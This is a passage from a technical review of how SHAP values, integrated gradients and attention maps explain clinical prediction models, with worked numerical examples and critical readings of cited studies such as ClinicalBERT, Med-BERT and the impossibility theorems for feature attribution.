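Levy and colleagues applied SHAP only to the classifier in their suicide-risk system. They compared 4,584 US veterans who died by suicide with 22,657 controls, matched on medical facility, date and an existing risk score. A frozen encoder represented each note as 768 numbers, each averaged over all the words in the note. The classifier, XGBoost, turned those numbers into a probability, and a patient's score was the average probability across their notes. With text alone, the best AUC was 0.644. Matching on an existing risk score makes the task harder, but the explanations still describe a model that ranks patients only modestly better than chance.

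The group explained individual notes in two steps. First, they used SHAP to identify which of the 768 numbers most influenced XGBoost. Then they compared each word's embedding with the note's average on those numbers, and assigned the highest importance to the words that differed most.

The first step explains XGBoost, but the second only compares embeddings, without rerunning the model with the word removed. Suppose the most influential number in the embeddings averages 0.20 over a 501-word note and is 0.70 for the word "harm". "Harm" gets a high score, but leaving it out lowers the average only from 0.200 to 0.199. XGBoost's trees use cut-offs, so the prediction does not change unless a cut-off lies between those two values. Deleting the word from the note would also change the embeddings of the words around it, which the comparison does not account for.

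Unlike the original SHAP values, the word scores do not add up to the prediction, and how much a word stands out does not show whether it raised or lowered the risk.

The resulting word lists are hard to interpret. With the Clinical Longformer encoder, the top 40 words include "harm", "suicide" and "attempt", but also "minute", "done" and "bed". With BioClinicalBERT, "suicide" ranks 33rd, well behind "blood" and "shift". With Clinical BigBird, which had the highest AUC of the three encoders in most text-only comparisons, the list starts with "call", "name", "note" and "veteran" and does not include "suicide". Levy and colleagues describe the most influential terms as clinically meaningful, which fits the Clinical Longformer list much better than the Clinical BigBird list. Words such as "call" and "phone" may reflect staff contacting a patient they are worried about, or the second step may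 just pick out words with unusual embeddings. Testing this would require removing the words and rerunning the encoder and XGBoost.

The group's analysis of whole sets of notes depends less on crediting single words. They clustered notes by their SHAP values, which put together notes that XGBoost had treated alike, and then looked for words typical of each cluster. Clusters from patients in the high-risk tier featured "suicide", "plan" and "safety", while those from the low-risk tier featured "refill", "tablet" and "clinic". This gives a rough picture of the kinds of notes the model separates, but it can't establish which words produced a prediction.

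### Phrases in intensive care notes

SHAP scores are easier to judge when they are for phrases rather than embedding numbers. In *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction*, Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) predicted death among 38,469 intensive care patients from measurements and from notes written in the first 24 hours. They ran SHAP separately on the two kinds of data. In the notes, "recent stroke", "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing) and "fevers" raised the predicted risk. "No pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), "no pleural effusions" and "no radiographic evidence of aspiration" lowered it.

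A model that only counted words might treat "pneumothorax" as a sign of higher risk even after "no". The negative SHAP values for the negated phrases suggest that this model takes the "no" into account. But "no pneumothorax" is a stock phrase in chest X-ray reports, so the model may instead have learned that reports containing it tend to belong to patients who survive. Changing the phrase to "large pneumothorax" and checking whether the predicted risk rises would help distinguish these explanations.

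Separate analyses also leave out how the system combines its sources. The model has one branch for measurements and one for notes, and each assigns shares of belief to death, survival and "don't know". Dempster's rule then merges these shares, giving less influence to a branch that assigns more to "don't know". In a hypothetical case, the measurements branch assigns 0.1 to death, 0.8 to survival and 0.1 to "don't know". The notes branch assigns 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, but without the phrase "recent stroke" it would assign 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If "don't know" is split evenly between death and survival, the phrase raises the risk of death from 35% to 65% in the notes branch alone, but only from 11% to 23% after merging.

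The notes also contributed little to accuracy. The best combined model had an AUC of about 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the best model using measurements alone and 0.73 for the best using notes alone. A list of sensible phrases can therefore lead clinicians to overestimate how much the notes matter to the final prediction.

### When a language model fills in the form

In the lung cancer system of Kiermeyer and colleagues, SHAP explains only the survival forest. The forest uses age, sex and tumour stage from structured fields in the hospital's records, plus the facts and scores that Llama 4 Scout extracted from the notes. Tumour stage had the most influence on the predictions. A yes-or-no item for a complicated course of disease came second, followed by the language model's scores for survival and physical condition. In a second group of 814 people with colon cancer, the same two scores came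 right after stage and age.

Two of the four most influential inputs are therefore Llama's judgements, which SHAP on the forest can't explain. The group did compare the physical condition score with doctors' ratings of how well patients could function. The correlation was −0.36 in lung cancer (negative because a higher rating means worse function), so the score matches the doctors' ratings only loosely.

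Errors can enter the data before SHAP is applied. Many patients had two types of document, and the group marked a yes-or-no item as present if Llama found it in either, so one false finding of impaired mobility was enough to put it on the form. SHAP would then correctly show that "impaired mobility" raised the forest's prediction, even though the patient walks without difficulty.

To check that stage, the group compared the form with the notes for illnesses that Llama had listed but the hospital's coded records lacked. In the lung cancer sample, 266 of these 269 illnesses were in the notes. This suggests that Llama rarely made up illnesses, but the check doesn't cover illnesses it missed.

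Kiermeyer and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could recover known facts from the embeddings used in one version of their system. The classifier recovered the patient's sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5. The embeddings therefore contain information about sex, but the survival forest may not have used it.

### Long records and integrated gradients

SHAP takes a lot of computation on long records, and the coded patient histories used in *X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) averaged about 2,400 events. Huang's group trained a second model to imitate the predictions of CLMBR-T-Base, the Stanford event model, and applied SHAP to the second model. Its predictions were similar to the original's, but two models can make similar predictions from different information. If nearly everyone with a diabetes code also has an insulin prescription, one model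 can rely on the code and the other on the prescription.

Several recent models of health records use integrated gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The method starts from a neutral baseline, moves in small steps to the patient's actual record, and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

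Here F is the model's output, x is the patient's record as embedding numbers, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual record. A token's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. As with SHAP, the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. If the output is a²b and both inputs go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b. SHAP gives each ½, because neither has any effect without the other.

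The main reason for the switch to integrated gradients is that it takes less computation on long records. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, point out that SHAP needs more runs as a record gets longer, whereas integrated gradients needs one run per integration step. Fifty steps take fifty runs whether the record has 100 events or 500, although each run takes longer on the longer record. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025), on infections in an Irish hospital, gives much the same reason. Integrated gradients requires gradients through the whole system, so it can't be used on Levy's combination of an encoder and decision trees.

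Integrated gradients also needs a baseline. Du and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros, while Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *BiPETE*, use padding tokens and keep the timing of the patient's visits. Points halfway between such a baseline and a real record don't correspond to any possible patient, so integrated gradients also relies on unrealistic inputs.

SHAP attributions can also reflect patterns in how care is delivered and recorded. In a model that predicts worsening asthma, Du and colleagues found that laboratory tests had some influence. Doctors order certain tests mostly for hospital inpatients, so an attribution to a test may reflect where the patient was. The group trained another version using which tests each patient had but not the results. Leaving out the results barely changed the AUC for predicting loss of asthma control (0.682 to 0.676), but lowered it from 0.867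 to 0.698 for predicting low blood sodium. The test results evidently add little to the asthma model's predictions, which the attributions alone would not have shown.

### Auditing a model across many patients

The best-supported use of SHAP in this field is checking a model's behaviour over a large number of patients, as in Delphi-2M. Averaging SHAP values across patients reduces the random error in individual values, and developers can compare the averages with the records by an independent method, as in the Nelson–Aalen check. No equivalent check exists for one patient's explanation, because that patient has only one history and one outcome.

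An audit still depends on developers knowing what to look for. Shmatko and colleagues could see the hospital artefact, which SHAP did not label, because they knew the source of each record and sorted the SHAP values by source. Hospitals could also sort the values by ward, type of note or the software that produced the record.

Average SHAP values also depend on which patients are included. When Lee and colleagues summarised what drove their predictions of alcohol and drug disorders, they included only patients whom the model had classified correctly, and dropped any code that pushed the prediction in opposite directions in the two outcome groups. This produces a cleaner list of risk factors but leaves out the patients the model got wrong, whose attributions would be the most useful to a developer looking for faults.

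## What a SHAP value does not establish

A clinician may misread a phrase's SHAP value as the amount by which the predicted risk would fall without that phrase. In the three-phrase note used earlier to explain SHAP, "metastatic cancer" has a SHAP value of 12 percentage points, but deleting it lowers the predicted risk by only 6 points because "hospice discussed" carries much the same information. SHAP divides the credit for that shared information between the two phrases, whereas deletion measures only what one phrase adds when the other is already there.

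### Deleting an input

Repetition widens this gap, and hospital notes are repetitive because doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30% if heart failure appears anywhere in the record and 10% if it doesn't, and the same copied sentence about heart failure appears in five daily notes. When SHAP adds the copies one at a time, only the first changes the prediction. Each copy is equally likely to come first, so each gets a SHAP value of +4. Deleting any single copy doesn't change the prediction, but deleting all five lowers it by 20 points. If the diagnosis is wrong and a doctor corrects it only in today's note, the model will still predict 30%. The coloured display is also misleading, because five faintly coloured sentences are easy to overlook beside one phrase with a value of +8, even though heart failure has the larger effect.

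Deleting an input can also change the output by more than the input's SHAP value. Naudot and colleagues give the example of an output that is 1 when two inputs are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, but each has a SHAP value of only 0.5.

A phrase can have a positive SHAP value even when deleting it from the note would raise the predicted risk. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death with the phrases "urinary infection" and "septic shock" both hidden, 18% with only "urinary infection" visible, 40% with only "septic shock" visible, and 36% with both visible. The risk is lower with both than with "septic shock" alone because patients survive septic shock more often when it comes from a urinary infection. "Urinary infection" raises the risk by 8 points when added first and lowers it by 4 when added second, so its SHAP value is the average,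 +2 points. Deleting it from the full note would raise the predicted risk from 36% to 40%.

Deletion effects explain a whole prediction poorly. Each of the five copies of "heart failure" would score zero, because the other four remain when it is deleted, and the diagnosis would seem to have played no part. SHAP is the better guide to which evidence contributed. But a doctor who suspects that an entry is wrong needs to know what the model would predict without it. Finding out requires deleting every passage that repeats the entry and running the model again.

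### Notes that nobody would write

Computing SHAP values involves running the model on notes with most of their text hidden, and the model may not have been trained on any notes like these. Suppose very short notes in the training data mostly came from patients who died soon after arrival. The model might then predict a high risk for an almost empty note, and ordinary phrases would get negative SHAP values merely because they make the note longer.

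Whether mask tokens prevent such errors depends on how the model was trained. Two papers on interactions between words, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), argue that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning without creating unfamiliar input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the narrower claim that a mask came to represent "no information" in its own model because that model learned to predict masked tokens at every position. Models trained only to predict the next token have no such baseline. Encoders such as ClinicalBERT are trained with mask tokens, but the usual recipe selects only about 15% of tokens at a time, whereas SHAP often hides half the note or nearly all of it.

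Developers can reduce the problem by including partly hidden records in training. The choice of mask may also matter less for some purposes than this reasoning suggests. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* compares several ways of removing the image from the input of a model that handles images and text. Blocking the model's attention to the image came closest to running it on text alone. But when 100 samples were ranked by how much the model relied on language rather than the image, the other methods all produced nearly the same ranking as blocking attention (a rank correlation of at least 0.947, where 1 is identical). This is reassuring for comparisons between samples, but it may not apply to the ranking of phrases within a single note, which is what a doctor reading that note depends on.

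### Inputs that normally occur together

Another way to avoid unrealistic notes is to fill the gaps with content that fits the rest of the record. This changes the value function, and with it the SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two main versions:

- An interventional value function keeps the known inputs fixed and fills in the missing ones from a reference group, whether or not the combination is realistic.
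- A conditional value function fills in the missing inputs only with values found among patients who share the known ones.

The two give the same SHAP values when inputs are independent, but medical facts rarely are. Suppose half of all patients have both a diabetes code and an insulin prescription, and the other half have neither. A model doesn't use the code, and predicts a 30% risk for patients prescribed insulin and a 10% risk for the rest. The table shows its average prediction for a patient who has both, depending on which inputs are known.

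| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Diabetes code | 20% | 30% |
| Insulin | 30% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

The interventional SHAP values are 0 for the diabetes code and +10 for insulin. The conditional values are +5 each, because the diabetes code is enough to infer insulin. The conditional version therefore credits an input the model never uses. The interventional version avoids this, but only by running the model on patients with a diabetes code and no insulin, who don't exist in these data. This is harmless for such a simple model, but a more complex one could predict almost anything for these patients.

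A developer who wants to know whether a model uses a patient's insurance status needs interventional SHAP values, while a researcher asking what information in the record is associated with a high prediction may prefer conditional ones. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a SHAP value of zero also depends entirely on the value function.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using conditional averages, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that these are hard to estimate and that the SHAP software uses a simpler version by default. For a linear model, this interventional SHAP value is the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If a model adds 3 points of risk per unit of lactate and the average lactate is 2, the SHAP value for a patient's lactate of 4 is +6, however closely lactate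 is correlated with other test results.

For text, the conditional approach uses a second language model to fill the gaps with plausible words, which add their own meaning. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, illustrates this with a BERT classifier that labels the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In one version, with "confusing" replaced by "brief", the classifier gave a 3% probability of a negative review. When "practice" also replaced "plot", the probability rose to 51%. In this comparison, restoring "plot" seems to make the review far less negative, although Lu's reference ranking puts "plot" second among the words that support the negative label. Lu proposes giving more weight to replacement words that give the classifier little information about the label.

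The same thing could happen in a clinical note. If "metastatic cancer" were removed from beside "hospice discussed", a language model filling the gap would probably write in another terminal illness. The predicted risk would stay high, so SHAP would give "metastatic cancer" little credit for its part in the prediction.

### One number for each word

A single SHAP value can obscure how a model handles negation. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with both words of "no pneumothorax" hidden, 10% with only "no" visible, 20% with only "pneumothorax" visible, and 8% with both visible. Adding "no" to "pneumothorax" lowers the prediction from 20% to 8%, so the model has not missed the negation. The SHAP values are +4 percentage points for "pneumothorax" and −6 for "no". SHAP's display would therefore colour "pneumothorax" red in a note about a patient who doesn't have one, and a clinician might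 conclude that the model had missed the negation.

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. For two inputs, a and b, it is

$$I(a,b)=v(\{a,b\})-v(\{a\})-v(\{b\})+v(\varnothing)$$

which here is 8 − 20 − 10 + 10 = −12. By itself, "pneumothorax" adds 10 points and "no" adds nothing. SHAP divides the −12 equally between them, which produces the +4 and the −6. Reporting +10, 0 and −12 would tell the reader much more.

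The interaction between two phrases can also depend on which other phrases are present. In the three-phrase note, the interaction between "metastatic cancer" and "hospice discussed" is −16 when "walks independently" is hidden and −10 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index, which averages over contexts much as SHAP does, is −13, and the negative sign means that the phrases overlap.

Researchers have begun to apply interactions to language models. Lu computed them for pairs of words in the film review and found that "confusing" pushed towards the negative label whichever word it was paired with. The ordinary index gives only one number per pair, which can't show which word dominates, so Lu proposes a directional version. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses interactions to study how a model's output depends on the wording of a prompt, and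 *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* uses them to study how one model is trained to imitate another. Interactions still rely on masking, as SHAP values do, so unrealistic inputs can distort both.

SHAP interaction values are hard to use on a ward mainly because there are so many of them. A 500-token note has 124,750 pairs of tokens, and a phrase such as "no evidence of pneumothorax" involves more than two tokens. It is simpler to treat the whole phrase as one unit. "No pneumothorax" then gets a value of −2, which matches its meaning. Someone still has to decide which words belong together, and in a long note the negation may be several lines away from the finding.

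### Contribution and cause

"Hospice discussed" has a SHAP value of +12, but cancelling the discussion would not lengthen the patient's life. Doctors usually discuss hospice because the patient is already dying. Misreading the SHAP value of a treatment can be more dangerous. Doctors give noradrenaline to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, and many of those patients die, so a model can learn to associate the drug with death. A large positive SHAP value for noradrenaline would then accurately describe the model's prediction, but a doctor who stopped the infusion because of it could kill the patient.

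The word "interventional" can be confusing because in SHAP the intervention is on the model's input. Masking "noradrenaline" shows what the model predicts from a different note, not what would happen to the patient without the drug. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions describe causal effects only under certain assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state these assumptions and the data satisfy them even less often.

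Causal Shapley values, which *Null importance* also discusses, are meant to build in such assumptions. They fill in the missing inputs according to what would follow if someone set the known inputs from outside. If a model uses lung disease but not smoking, smoking's ordinary interventional value is zero, but its causal value can be positive because smoking makes lung disease more common. The method requires a diagram of which factors cause which, and drawing one for everything in a hospital record would be very difficult. The result is still an effect on the predicted risk, which may differ from the effect on the patient.

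SHAP values can suggest associations worth investigating, but a feature with a large SHAP value is not necessarily one that clinicians can treat. Age, for example, may well have the largest SHAP value in a model that predicts death. Deciding whether to treat requires a trial, or an observational study designed to estimate the treatment's effect.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) asks whether attributions alone can show how a model responds to small changes in an input. Consider two models that use only lactate. Both predict a 30% risk for a patient with a lactate of 4, and both average 20% over the reference patients, so lactate has a SHAP value of +10 percentage points in both. Yet around a lactate of 4, the first model's prediction may rise with lactate while the second's falls. The SHAP value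 is the same because it compares the prediction at 4 with the average, which doesn't show how the prediction would change if lactate were slightly higher or lower.

The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness, another name for the efficiency axiom, and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

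For any such method, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the attributions cannot reliably distinguish two kinds of local model behaviour, such as rising and falling output. The test's guaranteed specificity is at most 1 minus its guaranteed sensitivity. A test that detects 80% of one kind in the worst case can therefore be guaranteed to recognise no more than 20% of the other. Someone could match that performance by ignoring the model and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time.

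SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to describe this result as a proof that the two cannot coexist.

The theorem assumes that the input can take many values, that some reference patients have values outside the small range of interest, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to include awkward cases. Neural networks are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not, and SHAP describes linear models correctly. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a defender of SHAP could reply that models trained on real data may be better behaved.

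Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input would raise a model's output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that measure only how the output responds to small changes in the input, such as the gradient, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

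These findings do not transfer directly to clinical notes, where a phrase is either present or absent and has no slope, but SHAP values for phrases are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a model starts at 10%, adds 12 points for each of the two alarming phrases and subtracts 6 for "walks independently", with no interactions. It has exactly the same SHAP values as the model in the three-phrase example, but deleting "metastatic cancer" lowers its prediction by 12 points, compared with 6 for the model in the example.

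SHAP values are most dangerous in practice when people read a value near zero as "no effect", because large effects can also cancel out to zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of relative survival.

They recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Testing whether one phrase in a note matters takes only one extra run.

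### Irrelevant inputs with large values

Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP on different grounds. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones, and can even give a relevant input zero, so the fault doesn't come from approximation. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take, and that would lose this guarantee if any input were removed. All other inputs are irrelevant. The paper assumes yes-or-no inputs with every combination equally common. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

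*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. Its numbers, rescaled to look like risks, could describe a model that predicts 20% for any patient on dialysis, with or without a fever. For patients not on dialysis, the model predicts 25% with a fever and 5% without. For a patient who is on dialysis and has a fever, dialysis alone determines the prediction, and fever is irrelevant.

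| Known inputs | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 17.5% |
| Dialysis | 20% |
| Fever | 22.5% |
| Both | 20% |

Dialysis raises the average prediction by 2.5 points when added first and lowers it by 2.5 when added second, so its SHAP value is 0, while fever's is +2.5. A doctor who ranked the inputs by SHAP value would wrongly focus on fever instead of dialysis.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, found the same problem in a published diagnostic decision tree with nine inputs, including age, vomiting, neck stiffness and petechiae (tiny bleeds in the skin). In 151 of the 768 possible combinations of inputs (19.7%), at least one irrelevant input had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In one combination, the absence of petechiae was irrelevant but had a value of −0.143, about three times the size of the value for vomiting, which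 was relevant. The share of patients affected could be higher or lower than 19.7%, depending on how often the problematic combinations occur in practice.

One defence of SHAP is that it measures something different from relevance. Petechiae do affect the tree's output for other patients, so the null player axiom doesn't require their value to be zero. In the dialysis example, the zero is a correct average of two opposite effects. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this defence and reply that a measure of importance misleads people if it assigns zero to an input that determines the prediction. They are right about the common practice of reading SHAP values as a ranking of importance, but their examples do not show that the Shapley values are calculated incorrectly.

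Létoffé and colleagues quote another defence of SHAP, that it has been effective in practice and has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. SHAP can give useful results across thousands of cases and still rank features misleadingly for one patient.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, which *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) had already identified as the source of the trouble. The new function is 1 if the known inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives dialysis a score of 1 and fever a score of 0. They compared the five inputs ranked highest by the new scores with the five ranked highest by SHAP. The average overlap, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flower measurements. The digit result fits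 their conclusion that the two sets of scores are essentially uncorrelated, but the iris result does not.

The new scores suit yes-or-no decisions better than predicted risks. Almost any word can move a predicted risk from 28.3% to 28.2%, so hardly any word would be strictly irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues handle this by ignoring changes below a set tolerance. A hospital could also apply the test to its alert threshold to find which facts are enough to trigger the alert, whatever else is in the note. But for complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it could miss an exception outside the sample.

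### Disagreement between explanations

Different explanation methods often rank the same inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of this disagreement arises because methods such as SHAP and leave-one-out measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, such as the value function and the baseline.

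Rankings can also change when developers retrain a model. If creatinine and urea carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on creatinine, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on urea. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such interchangeable inputs can be faithful to each model, remain stable across retraining and order every input without ties. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

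Their result concerns an input's average importance across a dataset, so it doesn't show that the SHAP values for a particular prediction are wrong. It does mean a hospital could update its model and see a new "most important factor" even though nothing about the patients or the disease had changed. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting inputs as tied when their order remains uncertain. This is practical for small tree-based models, but retraining a large language model that many times would be very expensive. The average also describes all 25 models together, while the hospital uses only one of them.

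Disagreement can be deliberate as well: a developer can build a model that produces misleading SHAP values while its predictions stay almost the same.

### The steps between input and output

Suppose two systems give identical predictions for every version of the three-phrase note. One looks up the answer in an eight-row table. The other infers from "metastatic cancer" that the cancer is stage IV, estimates how long such patients live, and adjusts the estimate for mobility. Both have the same SHAP values of +12, +12 and −6. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance. It is often an advantage, because a prediction's explanation shouldn't change when a programmer merely rewrites the code.

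A SHAP value describes how a model's output varies as its inputs vary, averaged according to a chosen value function. It does not show the intermediate steps, such as whether the model inferred the stage of a cancer or how it combined one phrase with another. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish local explainability, which concerns particular predictions, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. SHAP belongs to the first category.

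## Attention maps and whether they explain a prediction

Attention is one of the intermediate steps that SHAP values leave out. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's embedding takes in information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much it takes from each. Software can record these weights while the model runs and colour each word of a note by its weight, producing an attention map. This needs no masking and little extra computation, so researchers have often presented attention maps as explanations. Since 2019 they have disagreed about whether heavily weighted words determined the prediction.

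### How attention works

To update one token's embedding, a layer does the following:

1. It multiplies every token's embedding by three tables of learned numbers. This gives each token three new lists of numbers, called its query, key and value.
2. It multiplies the query of the token being updated by each token's key, number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by √d, where d is the length of the lists. The result is a score for each token.
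3. It converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results to get the update.

Atakishiyev and colleagues give the standard formula for all tokens at once:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

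Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. An attention map shows only the softmax weights and leaves out V, the information they are applied to.

Suppose a simple risk model with a single attention step gives three words scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that, at a weight of 1, the words' values would change the log-odds of death by 0.1, 1.0 and −0.5 respectively.

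| Word | Score | Attention weight | Effect of value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "admitted" | 2 | 0.665 | +0.1 | +0.067 |
| "sepsis" | 1 | 0.245 | +1.0 | +0.245 |
| "walking" | 0 | 0.090 | −0.5 | −0.045 |

An attention map would colour "admitted" darkest, although "sepsis" contributes almost four times as much. The map also can't show that "walking" lowers the risk, because attention weights are never negative.

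### From weights to a picture

Real models run several attention calculations, called attention heads, side by side in each layer, each with its own learned tables. ClinicalBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. For a passage of 512 tokens, these heads produce about 38 million attention weights, so anyone drawing a map has to leave most of them out or combine them.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes earlier findings that some attention heads in BERT, the model ClinicalBERT is based on, link each token to one a fixed distance away, while others link tokens that have a particular grammatical relation. With 144 heads, an analyst can probably find one that highlights medically sensible words, whether or not that head matters to the prediction.

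Averaging the heads avoids having to choose one, but it can hide a specialised head. If one of 12 heads gives "sepsis" a weight of 0.9 and the other 11 each give it 0.02, the average is about 0.09, so a word that gets 0.15 from every head would look more important.

Choosing a layer is harder, because embeddings mix as they move up the stack. By the last layer, the embedding at the position of "pneumothorax" may contain a good deal of information from the word "no" beside it. Attention rollout tries to trace this mixing back to the original words. Sarpong and Commey give its formula as

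$$\tilde{A}=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{A^{(\ell)}+I}{2}$$

where A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, and later layers multiply earlier ones from the left. The identity matrix, I, represents the part of each embedding that passes through a layer unchanged, which rollout assumes is half.

Suppose a two-layer model makes its prediction from a special classification token. In the second layer, this token gives a weight of 0.9 to "pneumothorax" and 0.1 to "no". In the first layer, "pneumothorax" gives 0.8 to "no" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens keep all their weight on themselves. A map of the second layer makes "pneumothorax" look nine times as important as "no". Rollout gives them 0.27 and 0.23, and the classification token keeps the other 0.5. But rollout doesn't account for the values, so it would also rank "admitted" above "sepsis" in the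 earlier example.

The way an attention map is drawn affects how useful people find it. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research abstracts by study type, with help from a transformer. The highlights showed attention weights from the model's last layer, averaged over its heads. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlights' helpfulness at 2.58 out of 5 when shading showed the weights and 1.75 when bars under the words showed them. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4 with either drawing style. The study is weak evidence about clinical use because it had only five participants and the task didn't involve patients.

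### Maps from clinical models

*ClinicalBERT* (Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath, 2020) presents attention as a way to interpret predictions of readmission within 30 days. The model was trained on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The paper's example is one sentence, typical of the notes, about a man with heart failure and sepsis. A grid shows the attention weights from one of the model's 144 heads, with the tokens being updated along one side and the tokens they attend to along the other. "Chronic" and "acute" got high weights whichever token was being updated.

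The attention map does not establish the paper's claims that a high weight between two tokens means their interaction predicts readmission, and that "chronic" is intuitively a predictor. The paper does not report removing "chronic" to see whether the prediction changed, and the other 143 attention heads may have behaved differently.

ClinicalBERT also splits long records into passages of up to 512 tokens and predicts a probability for each. It combines them with the formula

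$$P=\frac{P_{\max}+P_{\text{mean}}\,n/c}{1+n/c}$$

where n is the number of passages and the group set c to 2. Four passages with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a final risk of 0.5. If the first passage dropped to 0.2, the risk would fall to 0.2, but if one of the others dropped to zero, it would fall only to about 0.47. An attention map of any one passage doesn't show how much that passage matters to the final risk.

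*Med-BERT* (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to diagnosis codes instead of words. Attention heads in the first two of its six layers mostly linked codes within a visit or repeats of the same code. Medically meaningful links appeared in the middle two layers, and the patterns in the last layers were "diffused and difficult to interpret". In one example, a type 2 diabetes code attended mainly to the code for long-term insulin use in the same visit. When the diabetes code appeared again at a later visit, it attended to the insulin codes from both visits.

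Rasmy and colleagues suggest that such maps could help build trust, and report that clinical experts verified the examples. However, the diabetes example comes from the model before they fine-tuned it to predict any disease. It shows that the model links diabetes with insulin, which is true and reassuring, but it can't explain a prediction of heart failure, and the fine-tuned models had different attention patterns.

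*ExBEHRT* (Rupp, Peter and Pattipaka, 2023) presents an attention map from the model's last layer, which had been the hardest to interpret in Med-BERT. The model predicted whether people with cancer would die within six months of their first cancer diagnosis, and the map is for a 69-year-old woman with lung cancer. The position in her record that contained the cancer diagnosis got a lot of attention. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a connection between the diagnosis and the outcome. She died a year after the diagnosis, outside the six-month period. The map doesn't show whether the diagnosis raised or lowered her predicted risk.

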